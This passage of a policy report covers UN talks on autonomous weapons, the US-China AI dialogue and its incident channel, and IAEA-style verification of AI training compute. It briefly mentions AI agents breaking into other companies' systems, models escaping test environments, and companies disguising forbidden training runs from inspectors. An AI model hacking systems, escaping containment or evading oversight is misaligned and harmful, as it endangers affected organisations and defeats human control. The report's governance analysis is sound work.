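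The General Assembly can start treaty negotiations by a vote, and has done so with different results. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates exports of conventional weapons. Its supporters took the text to the Assembly, which adopted it days later by 154 votes to 3. China abstained but joined in 2020, while Russia has not joined. In 2017, after the Assembly had voted to open negotiations, 122 states adopted a treaty banning nuclear weapons. No nuclear-armed state took part in the negotiations or has joined the treaty.

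A vote on autonomous weapons could therefore produce a treaty within a few years, but the United States, Russia and Israel would probably ignore it at first. China is harder to predict. Antena 3 lists it among the states willing to accept a new protocol, but China abstained in October. A French researcher quoted by The Straits Times called its position "carefully cultivated ambiguity".

### The landmine precedent

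Campaigners for a treaty often cite the ban on anti-personnel landmines, which began with a similar failure. In May 1996 the parties to the same Convention tightened its rules on mines but could not agree on a ban. That October Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa by the end of 1997 to sign a ban. They negotiated it in Oslo, outside the UN, under rules that allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote. The United States asked for exceptions, did not get them and refused to sign. In December 1997, 122 states signed the Ottawa convention without the United States, Russia, China or India.

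The Mine Ban Convention changed a good deal even though some countries never joined. Its parties have destroyed more than 50 million stockpiled mines, the legal trade in mines has nearly ended, and some countries outside the convention have stopped making them.

The landmine treaty is an encouraging precedent because it shows that a coalition that leaves a blocked forum can finish a treaty in little more than a year. However, autonomous weapons differ from landmines in ways that are less encouraging. Armies had used landmines for decades and many officers thought they could do without them, whereas autonomous weapons are new and their military value is rising. Landmines are also physical objects that soldiers can count and destroy, while a software update could make a remotely piloted drone autonomous without changing how it looks from the outside.

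Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland have recently withdrawn from the Ottawa convention because they fear Russia, which never joined and has used mines heavily in Ukraine. A state that gives up a useful weapon while a hostile neighbour keeps it has a reason to reconsider when the danger grows. The pressure to withdraw would probably be stronger with a treaty on autonomous weapons, which an attacker can use in large numbers and a defender may need in order to respond in time.

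A treaty that restricted these weapons instead of banning them all would ease the problem. States could keep autonomous missile defences, for example, and give up only weapons that they cannot control or that target people. They would lose less by joining, but would find it harder to check whether other states were complying.

### No scientific panel for military AI

The General Assembly limited its Scientific Panel to non-military AI, so no comparable UN body assesses the evidence on autonomous weapons. Some of the governmental experts in Geneva have technical knowledge, but they represent states that may want to buy, sell or use the weapons.

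An independent panel could help with some of the disputed facts, such as how often a system mistakes a bus for a troop carrier, whether it fails more often in fog or against camouflage, and how well tests predict its behaviour in battle. These facts directly affect whether an army can anticipate a weapon's effects. The Scientific Panel's finding that there is no guarantee AI agents will follow instructions also seems relevant, but the panel's mandate does not let its members apply that finding to weapons.

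The nearest substitute is outside the UN. An independent commission on military AI published a report in September 2025, and the organisers of an intergovernmental summit, which had been moved from 2025 to February 2026, drew on it for their closing text. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* reports that only 35 of the 85 participating countries signed the text.

A military panel would also have worse access to evidence than the civilian one. Governments keep test results and combat records secret, and Anews notes that public information often does not show how much a human was involved in a particular attack. The panel might have to rely on published research and whatever armies chose to disclose.

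Better science would probably not have saved the November mandate, because Russia objected to negotiating at all and had a veto. The landmine campaign used expert evidence, including a 1996 ICRC study of past wars which concluded that the mines had limited military value. That evidence helped willing governments justify giving up the weapon, but it did not persuade Russia or the United States to join. A panel on military AI could give similar help to states that might negotiate outside the Convention. It could also show them which autonomous weapons armies can use predictably, which they would need to know to decide where a prohibition should begin.

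## The US-China dialogue on AI and its relation to the UN

Any one of 128 governments can stall the talks on autonomous weapons by objecting. The United States and China have also begun to discuss AI safety between themselves. By early December 2026 they had agreed to keep talking and to set up a channel for AI incidents, but neither had publicly accepted a limit on the models its companies may build.

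A bilateral understanding records what two governments accept or intend to do. It can be a treaty, but it is usually only politically binding. Suppose an AI agent running on servers in Virginia breaks into a power company in Shanghai. If the two governments had held an exchange of views, Chinese officials might already know that such accidents happen. If they had a confidence-building measure, such as an incident channel, US officials could tell their Chinese counterparts within the hour that nobody had ordered an attack. If they had agreed on a limit on conduct, the United States might have had to keep such agents off the open internet. An exchange of views requires almost nothing of a government, while a limit on conduct makes it give up something it could otherwise do.

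### From Geneva to Beijing, 2024 to 2026

The United States and China held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, under President Biden. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, the Chinese complained about American restrictions on technology, and the two sides issued no joint text. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a mismatch, because Washington sent technical experts and Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* adds that China seemed to treat AI as one more subject on which cooperation could steady the whole relationship, as climate change had once been, while the Americans wanted a specialised channel for managing risk.

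The most specific result came in Lima on 16 November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This is the closest the two countries have come to agreeing on a limit to how they use AI. The United States had already made the same commitment in 2022, so only China's commitment was new. But the leaders did not agree on a way to verify it, and neither country was known to be planning to hand the decision to a machine. The commitment also doesn't cover AI systems that inform the decision, so a president could comply with it while ordering a launch because an AI system had wrongly reported incoming missiles.

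The next formal step came in May 2026, when President Trump and Xi agreed during Trump's state visit to Beijing that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI. China's foreign ministry confirmed the agreement a few days later (South China Morning Post, 2026). In The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he did not think there would be any talks if China were leading the technology race. He wanted to start from American best practices and values and then "roll those out to the world". Taken literally, that plan would have other governments receive the rules without helping to write them.

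### Two accounts of the Washington summit

The two countries' trade teams met in New York and Washington from 20 to 23 September, just before Xi's state visit. China's Commerce Ministry, quoted in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*, said Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng were to establish the AI dialogue within the existing trade consultations, and that the two sides had already held its first session. Economic officials now lead on both sides, which removes the mismatch of 2024. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* cites the American government as placing the first talks in November, but both governments' texts refer to the "next exchange", which implies an earlier one.

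Each government published its own account when the summit ended. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the full Chinese text. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) contains the American version, and ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reprints the American passage on the dialogue.

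| Point | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to SI" | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
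| Incident channel | Agreed, "for SI incidents" | Agreed, "for AI incidents" |
| Choice of term | Both sides agreed to say "super intelligence" | Not mentioned |

The two passages are so alike that officials must have negotiated the wording together. The obvious difference is the name of the subject. Superintelligence normally means AI that is far better than people at nearly everything. By that definition, the American version would cover systems that do not exist yet, and the break-in at the Shanghai power company would not be an "SI incident". But Berkowitz (2026) explains in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that "super intelligence" is simply Trump's preferred term for AI, so the difference probably has no practical effect.

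Although the dispute over the term was harmless, the two governments did not give the same account of it. Trump wrote that Xi "seemed to like" the new name. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's foreign ministry neither confirmed nor denied this, but said it "respects the US side's wording". Chinese officials kept saying "AI". They may find it harder to be so relaxed about a disagreement over whose model caused an accident.

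The Chinese list also suggests how much weight AI carried at the summit. AI is seventh of eight points, between cooperation against drugs and the arrival of two giant pandas at Zoo Atlanta. In a separate paragraph, the two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible, but there is no similar promise of a written agreement for the AI channel.

### November: Bessent's plans and the meeting in Shenzhen

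In New York on 10 November, Bessent gave the fullest American description of the dialogue. He said it was meant to guard against shared risks and to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to Reuters in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment "firmly in command". They would also have a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. Yeni Şafak reported that he had earlier suggested future talks could cover protocols for AI agents that nobody can control, and for the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors.

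Bessent's description goes further than the September texts, which do not mention testing or human judgment. But it was one government's account of what it expected, and exchanging practices is still an exchange of views. An American official could describe how the US tests models for hacking skills, and China could leave its own practices unchanged.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the Chinese account, which Global Times (2026) takes from Xinhua, Xi called on both countries to strengthen communication and coordination against AI's safety risks and to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". In the same account, both sides promised more cooperation on AI. The American government had not published its own account when Bloomberg reported on the meeting in *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, published in The Straits Times.

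The nearest thing to an American account is what Trump told reporters in Washington the next day. *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (Global Times, 2026) reports him saying that the two countries could work together on safeguards for "super intelligence", but also that "Whoever wins SI wins". The two remarks are compatible only if the safeguards do not slow the leader. In September, according to Reuters, he had said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. None of these accounts describes a safeguard that the two presidents agreed on.

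The US and Chinese presidents did sign a text in Shenzhen, together with President Vladimir Putin. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) has four points, on UN reform, oil products, international courts and nuclear weapons. It does not mention AI, although the three leaders promised a dialogue on nuclear risks and could easily have repeated the Lima sentence about human control. They committed to reforming the UN so that it responds better to global challenges and conforms to its "fundamental mission of international peace and security". That wording is closer to the American view that the UN should leave technology alone than to China's support for a leading UN role in AI.

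### What the texts leave out

By early December, neither government appears to have announced that the November session had taken place or that the channel was working. They may have met quietly, but China does not keep all such meetings quiet. Its Commerce Ministry announced the first meeting of the new Board of Trade, held by video on 13 November, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, too late for this report to cover the results.

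The September texts have no legal force, and Xinhua calls the results "deliverables and understandings". If the two governments had meant to conclude a treaty, Article 102 of the UN Charter would have required them to register it with the UN, where every other government could read it. Without registration, outsiders cannot tell whether a more detailed text exists.

The texts also do not define an incident. Berkowitz notes that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would have to tell the other. The breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents shows how difficult it is to choose a definition. One American company's agents attacked another American company's systems, so a definition based on harm to the other country would exclude the breach. A definition based on loss of control would include it, and would oblige the American government to tell China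 about a serious security failure at its leading AI company. The American government might well refuse, and China would probably be no more willing to report on its own companies.

The channel has no starting date, and the texts do not say which office answers in each capital, how quickly it must reply, or whether companies must tell their own governments about an incident in time. The last gap may matter most, because a US official cannot warn Beijing about an accident that a US company has not reported. Before the summit, Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) proposed that the two sides first establish a way to define urgent safety concerns. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that agreement between leaders "produces a channel rather than a process" if no agencies can evaluate models, define thresholds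 and authorise follow-up.

There is no verification, but an incident channel needs less of it than a limit on conduct would. If Washington says that the agent in Shanghai was an accident, Beijing can compare this with what its own engineers find in the power company's logs. Beijing would have little evidence to check a claim that no American company is training a model above an agreed size.

Some Chinese experts favour a narrow arrangement. A scholar quoted by the newsletter AI Safety in China calls a sweeping framework for cooperation "unrealistic" and recommends areas where the risks are clearly shared, such as exchanges on safety evaluation, joint or parallel exercises, agreed terminology and communication about incidents. According to a text from Tsinghua CISS, a security institute in Beijing, communication is urgent because when two powers distrust each other, either could easily mistake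 an AI-enabled cyber incident for intentional escalation. That is a good reason to have the channel even if the dialogue achieves nothing else. But a channel works only if both sides answer, and in February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after American forces had shot down a Chinese balloon.

### Talking about safety while restricting chips

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, Global Times reports. Remote access lets a Chinese company rent computing power in a foreign data centre without importing the chips. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, and the Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures. According to Bloomberg, the US Treasury helped draft the latest restrictions, so Bessent leads the US side of the AI dialogue while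 also running a department that works to keep China behind in AI.

The American position is consistent, since Bessent said in May that the talks depended on the American lead, which chip controls are meant to protect. Cui Fan, a Chinese trade economist quoted by Global Times, describes the American aim as managing risks together while keeping the technological advantage. The arrangement is harder for China to accept. Because it is trying to catch up, China has reason to suspect that a shared rule on testing or model size would keep it behind, and a new restriction in the week of a summit makes that suspicion more reasonable.

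Holding the AI dialogue within the trade talks adds to the danger. The truce in the trade war runs only until 10 January 2027. China has broken off talks because of other disputes before. It suspended climate talks in 2022 after a senior American politician visited Taiwan, and nuclear arms control talks in 2024 over American weapons sales to the island. If the truce collapses, the AI dialogue could easily end too, just when the two governments trust each other least.

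### Do bilateral deals replace multilateral ones or prepare them?

Among people who follow the UN process, pessimists about the US-China dialogue expect the two powers to lose interest in other countries if they can settle matters between themselves, while optimists expect an agreement between them to become the core of a global one. Three agreements from the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union managed nuclear risks while competing fiercely, give some support to both views.

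#### The hotline of 1963

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive. On 20 June 1963, the two governments signed a memorandum on a direct teleprinter link, which was working by 30 August, about ten weeks later. Roughly ten weeks also passed between the Washington summit of 2026 and early December of that year.

The 1963 memorandum established the link for use "in time of emergency" but did not define an emergency, and later negotiators did not define an AI incident either. An annex did specify the cable route, a backup radio circuit and the equipment each side would supply. The lack of a definition did little harm because the users were heads of government who could judge for themselves when to write. During the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, President Lyndon Johnson used the line to explain the movements of American warships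 so that Moscow would not misread them. AI accidents will probably be more frequent and more technical than nuclear crises, and officials well below the president will have to decide which ones to report, so they need a definition more than Johnson did.

The hotline between the United States and the Soviet Union did not replace any work at the UN. The two countries negotiated it on the margins of an international disarmament conference in Geneva. Six weeks after signing it, they joined Britain in a treaty banning most nuclear tests, which more than 100 other states soon signed. The hotline neither caused nor hindered that treaty, which had its own long history.

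#### Incidents at sea, 1972

American and Soviet warships harassed each other through much of the 1960s, and some collided. In May 1972 the two governments signed an agreement on preventing incidents at sea. It barred commanders from simulating attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships, and required ships shadowing a formation to avoid hindering it. The two navies met every year to review the incidents that still occurred, and kept meeting when relations were bad. Serious incidents became rarer, although better relations in the 1970s may partly explain this.

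This agreement built on multilateral rules. Both sides instructed their captains to follow the international regulations for preventing collisions, which already applied to all shipping. Several Western governments later signed similar agreements with Moscow, and in 2014 more than twenty Pacific navies, including those of the United States and China, adopted a nonbinding code for unplanned encounters. The idea took four decades to spread this far and never became a global treaty.

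The annual review may be the part most worth copying for AI. Sailors on both sides understood each other's work and could discuss a near-collision without first resolving the wider disputes of the Cold War. Engineers who test AI models might be able to hold similar discussions if the US and Chinese governments let them meet separately from the negotiators on tariffs and chips.

#### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

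The optimists' best example is the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The General Assembly had unanimously asked for such an agreement in 1961, on Ireland's initiative. In 1965 the United States presented a draft to the disarmament conference in Geneva, and the Soviet Union presented a rival draft to the Assembly. They disagreed mainly about whether NATO could share control of nuclear weapons with West Germany, and they settled this in private. In August 1967 each submitted the same text in Geneva under its own name, leaving the article on inspection blank because they had not yet agreed on it.

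States without nuclear weapons then had the draft changed to strengthen their right to peaceful nuclear technology and commit the nuclear powers to negotiate on disarmament. The Assembly debated the text in the spring of 1968, the superpowers revised it once more, and on 12 June the Assembly commended it by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions. The treaty entered into force in 1970, and almost every state eventually joined. India never did, because it objected to a treaty that let five countries keep nuclear weapons and barred all others from having them.

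In this case, bilateral drafting clearly prepared the way for a multilateral treaty, but the conditions were favourable. The Assembly had asked for the treaty before the superpowers drafted it, and they worked in a forum where other governments could respond. Most importantly, Washington and Moscow wanted to stop other countries from acquiring nuclear weapons, so they needed those countries to sign, and those countries could ask for something in return.

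Part of the AI problem has the same structure. If the United States and China want to keep terrorists from using AI to design biological weapons, they will need help from every country where someone could host a capable model. Those governments could ask for access to the technology in return, as their predecessors did in 1968. An agreement to limit the most advanced American and Chinese models is different because, for now, the two governments could make it work largely without the other 191 members of the Assembly. The pessimists may be right that the two would settle that matter between themselves.

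It is harder to show that the current dialogue is already drawing the United States away from the UN, because the American government rejected a UN role in governing AI in February 2026, three months before it agreed to talk with China. Ending the dialogue now would not suddenly make the United States more willing to negotiate in the General Assembly.

### Shared words, no citation

China presents the two tracks as compatible. On 28 September a reporter asked its foreign ministry whether the dialogue would be a sufficient framework for global AI governance. According to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), the spokesperson Guo Jiakun answered that China wants the UN to be the main channel and is also willing to talk with the United States. Lianhe Zaobao's *AI合作机制偏美方思路？* reports that a reporter also asked that day whether China,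 which used to favour a broad multilateral approach, had accepted the narrower American one, with its focus on safety and on warnings between particular parties. Guo gave much the same answer, which avoids the question. The September texts suggest that the reporter was at least partly right, since they include the dialogue and the warnings but not the UN.

None of the texts from the Washington and Shenzhen summits cites the Scientific Panel or the International AI Safety Report, so they do not reach even a mention on the scale of uptake used earlier. They share some language with the reports: Xi wants AI to remain under human control, and Bessent has spoken of agents that nobody can control. But Xi and Biden had used the phrase "human control" in Lima in 2024, more than a year before the Panel had any members. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) shows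 that the two trade teams were already discussing AI by the time the Panel published its brief on loss of control on 21 September 2026. Officials who worried about runaway agents that month more likely got the idea from news of OpenAI's breach than from the UN.

The two processes could most easily help each other by agreeing on what counts as an incident. Yoshua Bengio asked the Security Council for a common definition two days before the Washington summit ended, and the incident channel cannot work well without one. If American and Chinese engineers agreed on what to report, other governments could adopt the same definition in the Global Dialogue. Alternatively, the Panel could compare possible definitions in a brief, and the two powers could choose one. Agreeing on a definition would not require either government to accept a limit on its models or concede anything about who should govern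 AI.

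## The IAEA as a model for inspecting AI

If the United States and China ever agreed to limit their AI models, each would want to check that the other was complying. Most proposals for such checks start from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes civil nuclear technology and inspects its use. The IAEA is good at detecting whether a government has diverted declared nuclear material. It has a weaker record of detecting material that governments hid, and it cannot force a government to stop diverting or hiding material.

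### From the Baruch Plan to a smaller agency

The General Assembly's first resolution, in January 1946, created a commission to bring atomic energy under international control. That March, a group of American officials and scientists finished a plan known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report. They saw "no prospect for security against atomic warfare" in agreements that relied only on inspection and similar police methods, according to a passage quoted in HistoryCentral's *Baruch Plan For Atomic Controls Announced*. They wanted an international authority to own the uranium mines and run the dangerous plants itself. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, they also argued that an authority that only enforced rules would not know enough to recognise new threats. The same could happen with AI, since an inspector who has never trained a large model may not notice the signs that a company is hiding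 one.

Bernard Baruch, the American negotiator, presented a revised plan in June 1946. He added penalties that no state could veto in the Security Council, according to a history of the plan by the Y-12 National Security Complex, an American nuclear site. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied with a proposal to ban nuclear weapons. Each side wanted the other to go first. The Soviet Union would have had to open its territory under Baruch's plan while the United States still had bombs, whereas Gromyko's proposal required the United States to give up its bombs before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was building.

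Ten of the commission's twelve members voted for Baruch's plan on 31 December 1946, but the Soviet Union, the one country racing to build its own bomb, abstained. The US Department of Energy's *International Control* describes the plan as "a dead letter" by early 1947. *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a study of these years, finds that radical schemes for international control can get broad support. In this case, that support achieved little without the Soviet Union.

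President Dwight Eisenhower made a smaller proposal to the General Assembly on 8 December 1953. *Atoms for Peace* (Eisenhower, 1953) proposed that governments give some of their uranium and fissionable material to an international agency, which would store it and supply it for medicine, agriculture and electricity. Eisenhower thought it a great virtue that this could begin without the "irritations and mutual suspicions" that came with any attempt at worldwide inspection. The IAEA, which people now cite as the model for inspection, therefore began as a way to postpone the argument about inspection.

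The bank of nuclear material never became important, because most countries preferred to deal directly with the United States or the Soviet Union. *You need to know about the Baruch Plan*, a forum post about lessons for AI, calls the IAEA "much weaker" than the authority proposed in 1946 would have been. That is true, but governments did create the IAEA, and its powers grew. Its first inspection rules covered only research reactors and small power reactors.

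### What the IAEA can require

The IAEA's Statute, which states began signing in October 1956, requires the agency to enlarge the contribution of atomic energy to "peace, health and prosperity" and to ensure, as far as it can, that its help is not used for any military purpose. The first task gives countries without a nuclear industry a reason to join and pay. A similar mandate for AI could attract the many governments in the General Assembly that want training and access before safety rules.

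Article XII of the IAEA's Statute gives inspectors access "at all times to all places and data" that they need. This applies only to the agency's own projects and to activities that governments have asked it to inspect, so a state can join without accepting inspections.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 turned this option into a duty for most countries. Parties without nuclear weapons must accept IAEA safeguards, meaning accounting and inspection, on all nuclear material in peaceful use. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* points out that the five recognised nuclear powers (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) have no such duty, and no timeline for the disarmament talks they promised. Each has volunteered some civilian facilities, and the IAEA inspects a selection of these, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across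 190 states in 2024*. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty and accept safeguards only on particular items.

If inspectors find a breach, they report it to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board of Governors. The Board consists of 35 governments, including those most advanced in nuclear technology, and takes most decisions by simple majority, with no veto. The Board calls on the state to correct the breach and reports the breach to the Security Council and the General Assembly. The IAEA can also cut off assistance, ask for the return of materials it supplied, and suspend a member's rights, but these penalties would have little effect on a government that built its own plant with its own uranium. Stronger penalties have to come from other governments or from the Security Council, where the five nuclear powers have a veto.

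### Accounting for plutonium

Safeguards work much like an audit of a shop's stock. The IAEA's glossary of safeguards terms describes the main steps:

1. **Declare.** The state reports how each nuclear facility works and what material it holds. Inspectors compare the building with the declared design.
2. **Measure.** The operator weighs the material, analyses samples and records everything that enters or leaves.
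3. **Seal.** Inspectors put seals on containers and install cameras, so that they can tell later whether anyone has moved the material.
4. **Inspect.** They return to check the records, count items and take their own measurements.
5. **Reconcile.** They compare the amount that should be there with the amount that is.

If a plant starts the year with 400 kg of plutonium, receives 300 kg and ships out 250 kg, its books should show 450 kg. If the stocktaking finds 447 kg, the 3 kg difference is called "material unaccounted for".

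To judge whether a gap matters, the IAEA uses "significant quantities", the approximate amounts of nuclear material from which it cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. A significant quantity is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (uranium that is at least 20% uranium-235). Inspectors also need to find a loss in time. The IAEA estimates that a state could turn plutonium metal into bomb components in 7 to 10 days, but would need one to three months if the plutonium were still in used reactor fuel, so it has to check the metal more often.

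The missing 3 kg may be a measurement error. For plants that extract plutonium from used fuel, the IAEA expects a typical error of about 1%. If a large plant handled 8,000 kg between two stocktakings, the error would be about 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Accounting alone could not show that nobody had taken enough for a bomb, so inspectors also rely on cameras, seals and more frequent checks. Inspectors expect no discrepancy when material comes in separate items, such as complete fuel assemblies, and computer chips are also separate items.

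The glossary lists some of the ways an operator can cheat, such as falsifying records, replacing real fuel assemblies with dummies, or borrowing material from another facility until the inspectors have left.

### Iraq and North Korea

Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and IAEA inspectors regularly visited its declared nuclear facilities in the 1980s and reported nothing missing. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council gave inspectors much wider rights, and they found a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Some of the work had taken place in undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha, the research centre they had been visiting. Until then the IAEA had mainly checked whether a state's declaration was correct, but Iraq showed that it also had to check whether the declaration was complete.

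The IAEA began to revise its methods in 1993, and in 1997 its Board approved a model Additional Protocol. A state that accepts the protocol must report on activities that ordinary safeguards do not cover, such as uranium mining and some research. Inspectors can visit more places at short notice and take samples from the surrounding area, where traces of enriched uranium may remain for years. More than 140 states have brought such a protocol into force. The protocol is voluntary, so a government that plans to cheat can decline it, although other governments will ask why.

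The system failed differently in North Korea, where inspectors found signs of a false declaration. In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium once, but analysis of samples suggested that it had done so several times. When the IAEA asked to see two suspected waste sites, North Korea refused and announced in March 1993 that it would leave the treaty. The Board referred the case to the Security Council, which only "called upon" North Korea to reconsider. North Korea left the IAEA in 1994, as Quartz mentions in an article on OpenAI's plans, but accepted monitoring of its main reactor under a deal with the United States. It expelled the inspectors in December 2002 and tested a bomb in October 2006. The Council imposed its first major sanctions that month, 13 years after the referral.

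The North Korean case seems more worrying for AI. Diplomats had 13 years between the referral and the test, and did not use them well. A large training run takes a few months, so even if an AI agency detected and reported a forbidden run, the model could be finished before a meeting took place.

### Which part of the model do AI proposals borrow?

An international agency could have three separate powers over AI: setting standards, inspecting companies, and stopping their work. Suppose a company is about to release a model that can break out of its test environment. The agency's standards would already include a method for detecting this ability. Its inspectors would check whether the company had used the method, and the agency would tell other governments if it had not. If the agency could also stop work, it would forbid the release. The IAEA can set standards and inspect, within limits,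 but it cannot stop work.

#### Agencies that could stop work

OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) popularized the comparison. Sam Altman and two colleagues wrote that the world would eventually need "something like an IAEA" for AI projects above a certain level of capability or computing power. The agency would inspect systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment. Restricting deployment goes well beyond anything the IAEA can do. In September 2026, Altman made much more modest requests to the Security Council, asking for common standards and channels for warnings.

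*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty that would ban large-scale AI training. It borrows the IAEA's round-the-clock surveillance and lets a technical body restrict how chips operate. *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, a June 2026 essay in Persuasion, also calls for a ban and argues that tests before release and export controls fall far short.

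The older idea from 1946, the authority that the Acheson-Lilienthal group wanted, also has supporters. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* considers a similar body, an "International Monopoly", which would not need to order other projects to stop because there would be none.

#### Agencies that inspect

According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024), António Guterres proposed an equivalent of the IAEA in 2023 to promote the safe use of AI, and noted that only member states could create it. They have not done so, and in 2024 his advisory body stopped short of recommending monitoring or enforcement.

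The most complete adaptation of the IAEA model is *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024). It proposes an International AI Agency that would set standards, monitor compliance and share the benefits of AI, as the IAEA does with nuclear energy. A separate "Secure Chips Agreement" would serve as the equivalent of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, allowing only countries with certified rules to import the most advanced chips. Belfield would build this system gradually, starting with joint work by national testing institutes and ending with trial inspections of data centres.

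He contrasts his plan with a proposal for an agency that would certify countries instead of inspecting projects. Inspectors would check whether a country's AI regulator was competent and did its job, much as the UN's civil aviation body audits national aviation authorities. Countries would probably accept this more readily because no foreigner would need to enter a company's data centre, but the agency would also be easier to deceive, especially if the regulator wanted its own country's companies to win.

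Accascina (2026), in *UN Approaching AI From Wrong Side*, wants the UN to have technical staff where companies develop and test the most advanced models. Britain and the United States already test some models under voluntary agreements, and he asks why the other 191 member states should not receive the same assurance. IAEA safeguards, however, establish whether anyone has diverted nuclear material, not whether a reactor is safe to run. The IAEA also writes reactor safety standards, but they bind governments only in projects that it assists, and national regulators do the inspecting. An international body that tested whether models were dangerous would be copying the IAEA's safety work, where the agency has the least authority.

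### What an AI inspector could count

Intelligence can't be measured physically, so most proposals rely on counting the resources developers need to produce it. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, running for weeks in buildings that use as much electricity as a town. Belfield notes that for many steps in making the chips, only one to three companies can do the work, whereas each type of equipment on the list of controlled nuclear exports has 6 to 59 manufacturers. He thinks inspectors could concentrate on five to ten of the world's biggest companies.

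The steps of nuclear accounting have fairly close equivalents for chips:

| Step | Equivalent for AI | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Declare | Governments register large data centres and the serial numbers of advanced chips | Companies have already sold millions of chips that no international register lists |
| Measure | Operators count their chips and log what they use them for | The count is easy to check, the log much less so |
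| Seal | Inspectors install cameras and seals that show any tampering | Technicians often have to replace failed chips |
| Inspect | Inspectors check chips at random and compare buildings with their plans | Inspectors come close to models that are worth stealing |
| Reconcile | Inspectors compare sales records with registered chips, and computing capacity with declared work | A company can describe a forbidden training run as something else |

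*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes several of these measures. Checks of a building's design could reveal hidden rooms, and satellite or infrared images could reveal undeclared data centres. Inspectors could also question implausible declarations, such as a large AI company's claim to have spent $1 billion of computing on weather simulations.

It is harder to tell what a chip is doing without reading the company's data. One method Belfield describes is to send coded challenges to chips at random. A chip that does not answer in time may be busy with an unreported training run. The draft treaty of 2025 would instead limit how fast chips can exchange data. Chips training a large model together must exchange far more data than chips answering users' questions, so a data centre with slow connections could keep running existing services but would struggle to train a new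 model.

Many of the best verification methods do not work yet. Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that more access, such as physical inspection of data centres, can often replace them. Relying on access makes an early agreement more feasible technically but probably less feasible politically, because governments would have to admit the most intrusive inspectors when they trusted one another least.

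#### How many chips does a large training run need?

Suppose a treaty required international inspection of every training run above 10²⁶ operations (1 followed by 26 zeros). A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report runs above the same threshold. Assume that each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations per second, roughly the speed of a leading AI chip in 2023, and that developers get 40% of that speed in practice.

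- Each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second.
- Ninety days have about 7.8 million seconds, so each chip performs about 3.1 × 10²¹ operations in that time.
- Dividing 10²⁶ by this number gives about 32,000 chips.

With cooling and other equipment, 32,000 such chips would draw around 50 megawatts. A data centre of that size is hard to hide from a government with satellites.

But developers also keep finding ways to get the same results with less computing. If their efficiency triples every year, then after two years they can match the original model with a ninth of the operations. They would need about 3,600 chips and five or six megawatts, which would not look unusual in an industrial estate. If the run took a year instead of 90 days, about 900 chips would be enough. After four years of such progress, about 400 chips could finish the run in 90 days.

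Physics prevents the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb from falling by two thirds every year, though some experts think the 8 kg threshold was always too high because a skilled designer needs less. An AI agency would have to keep lowering its threshold to catch models of the same capability, much as the parties to the ozone treaty keep adjusting their limits. Each reduction would bring more companies and universities under the agency's oversight, most of them doing harmless work.

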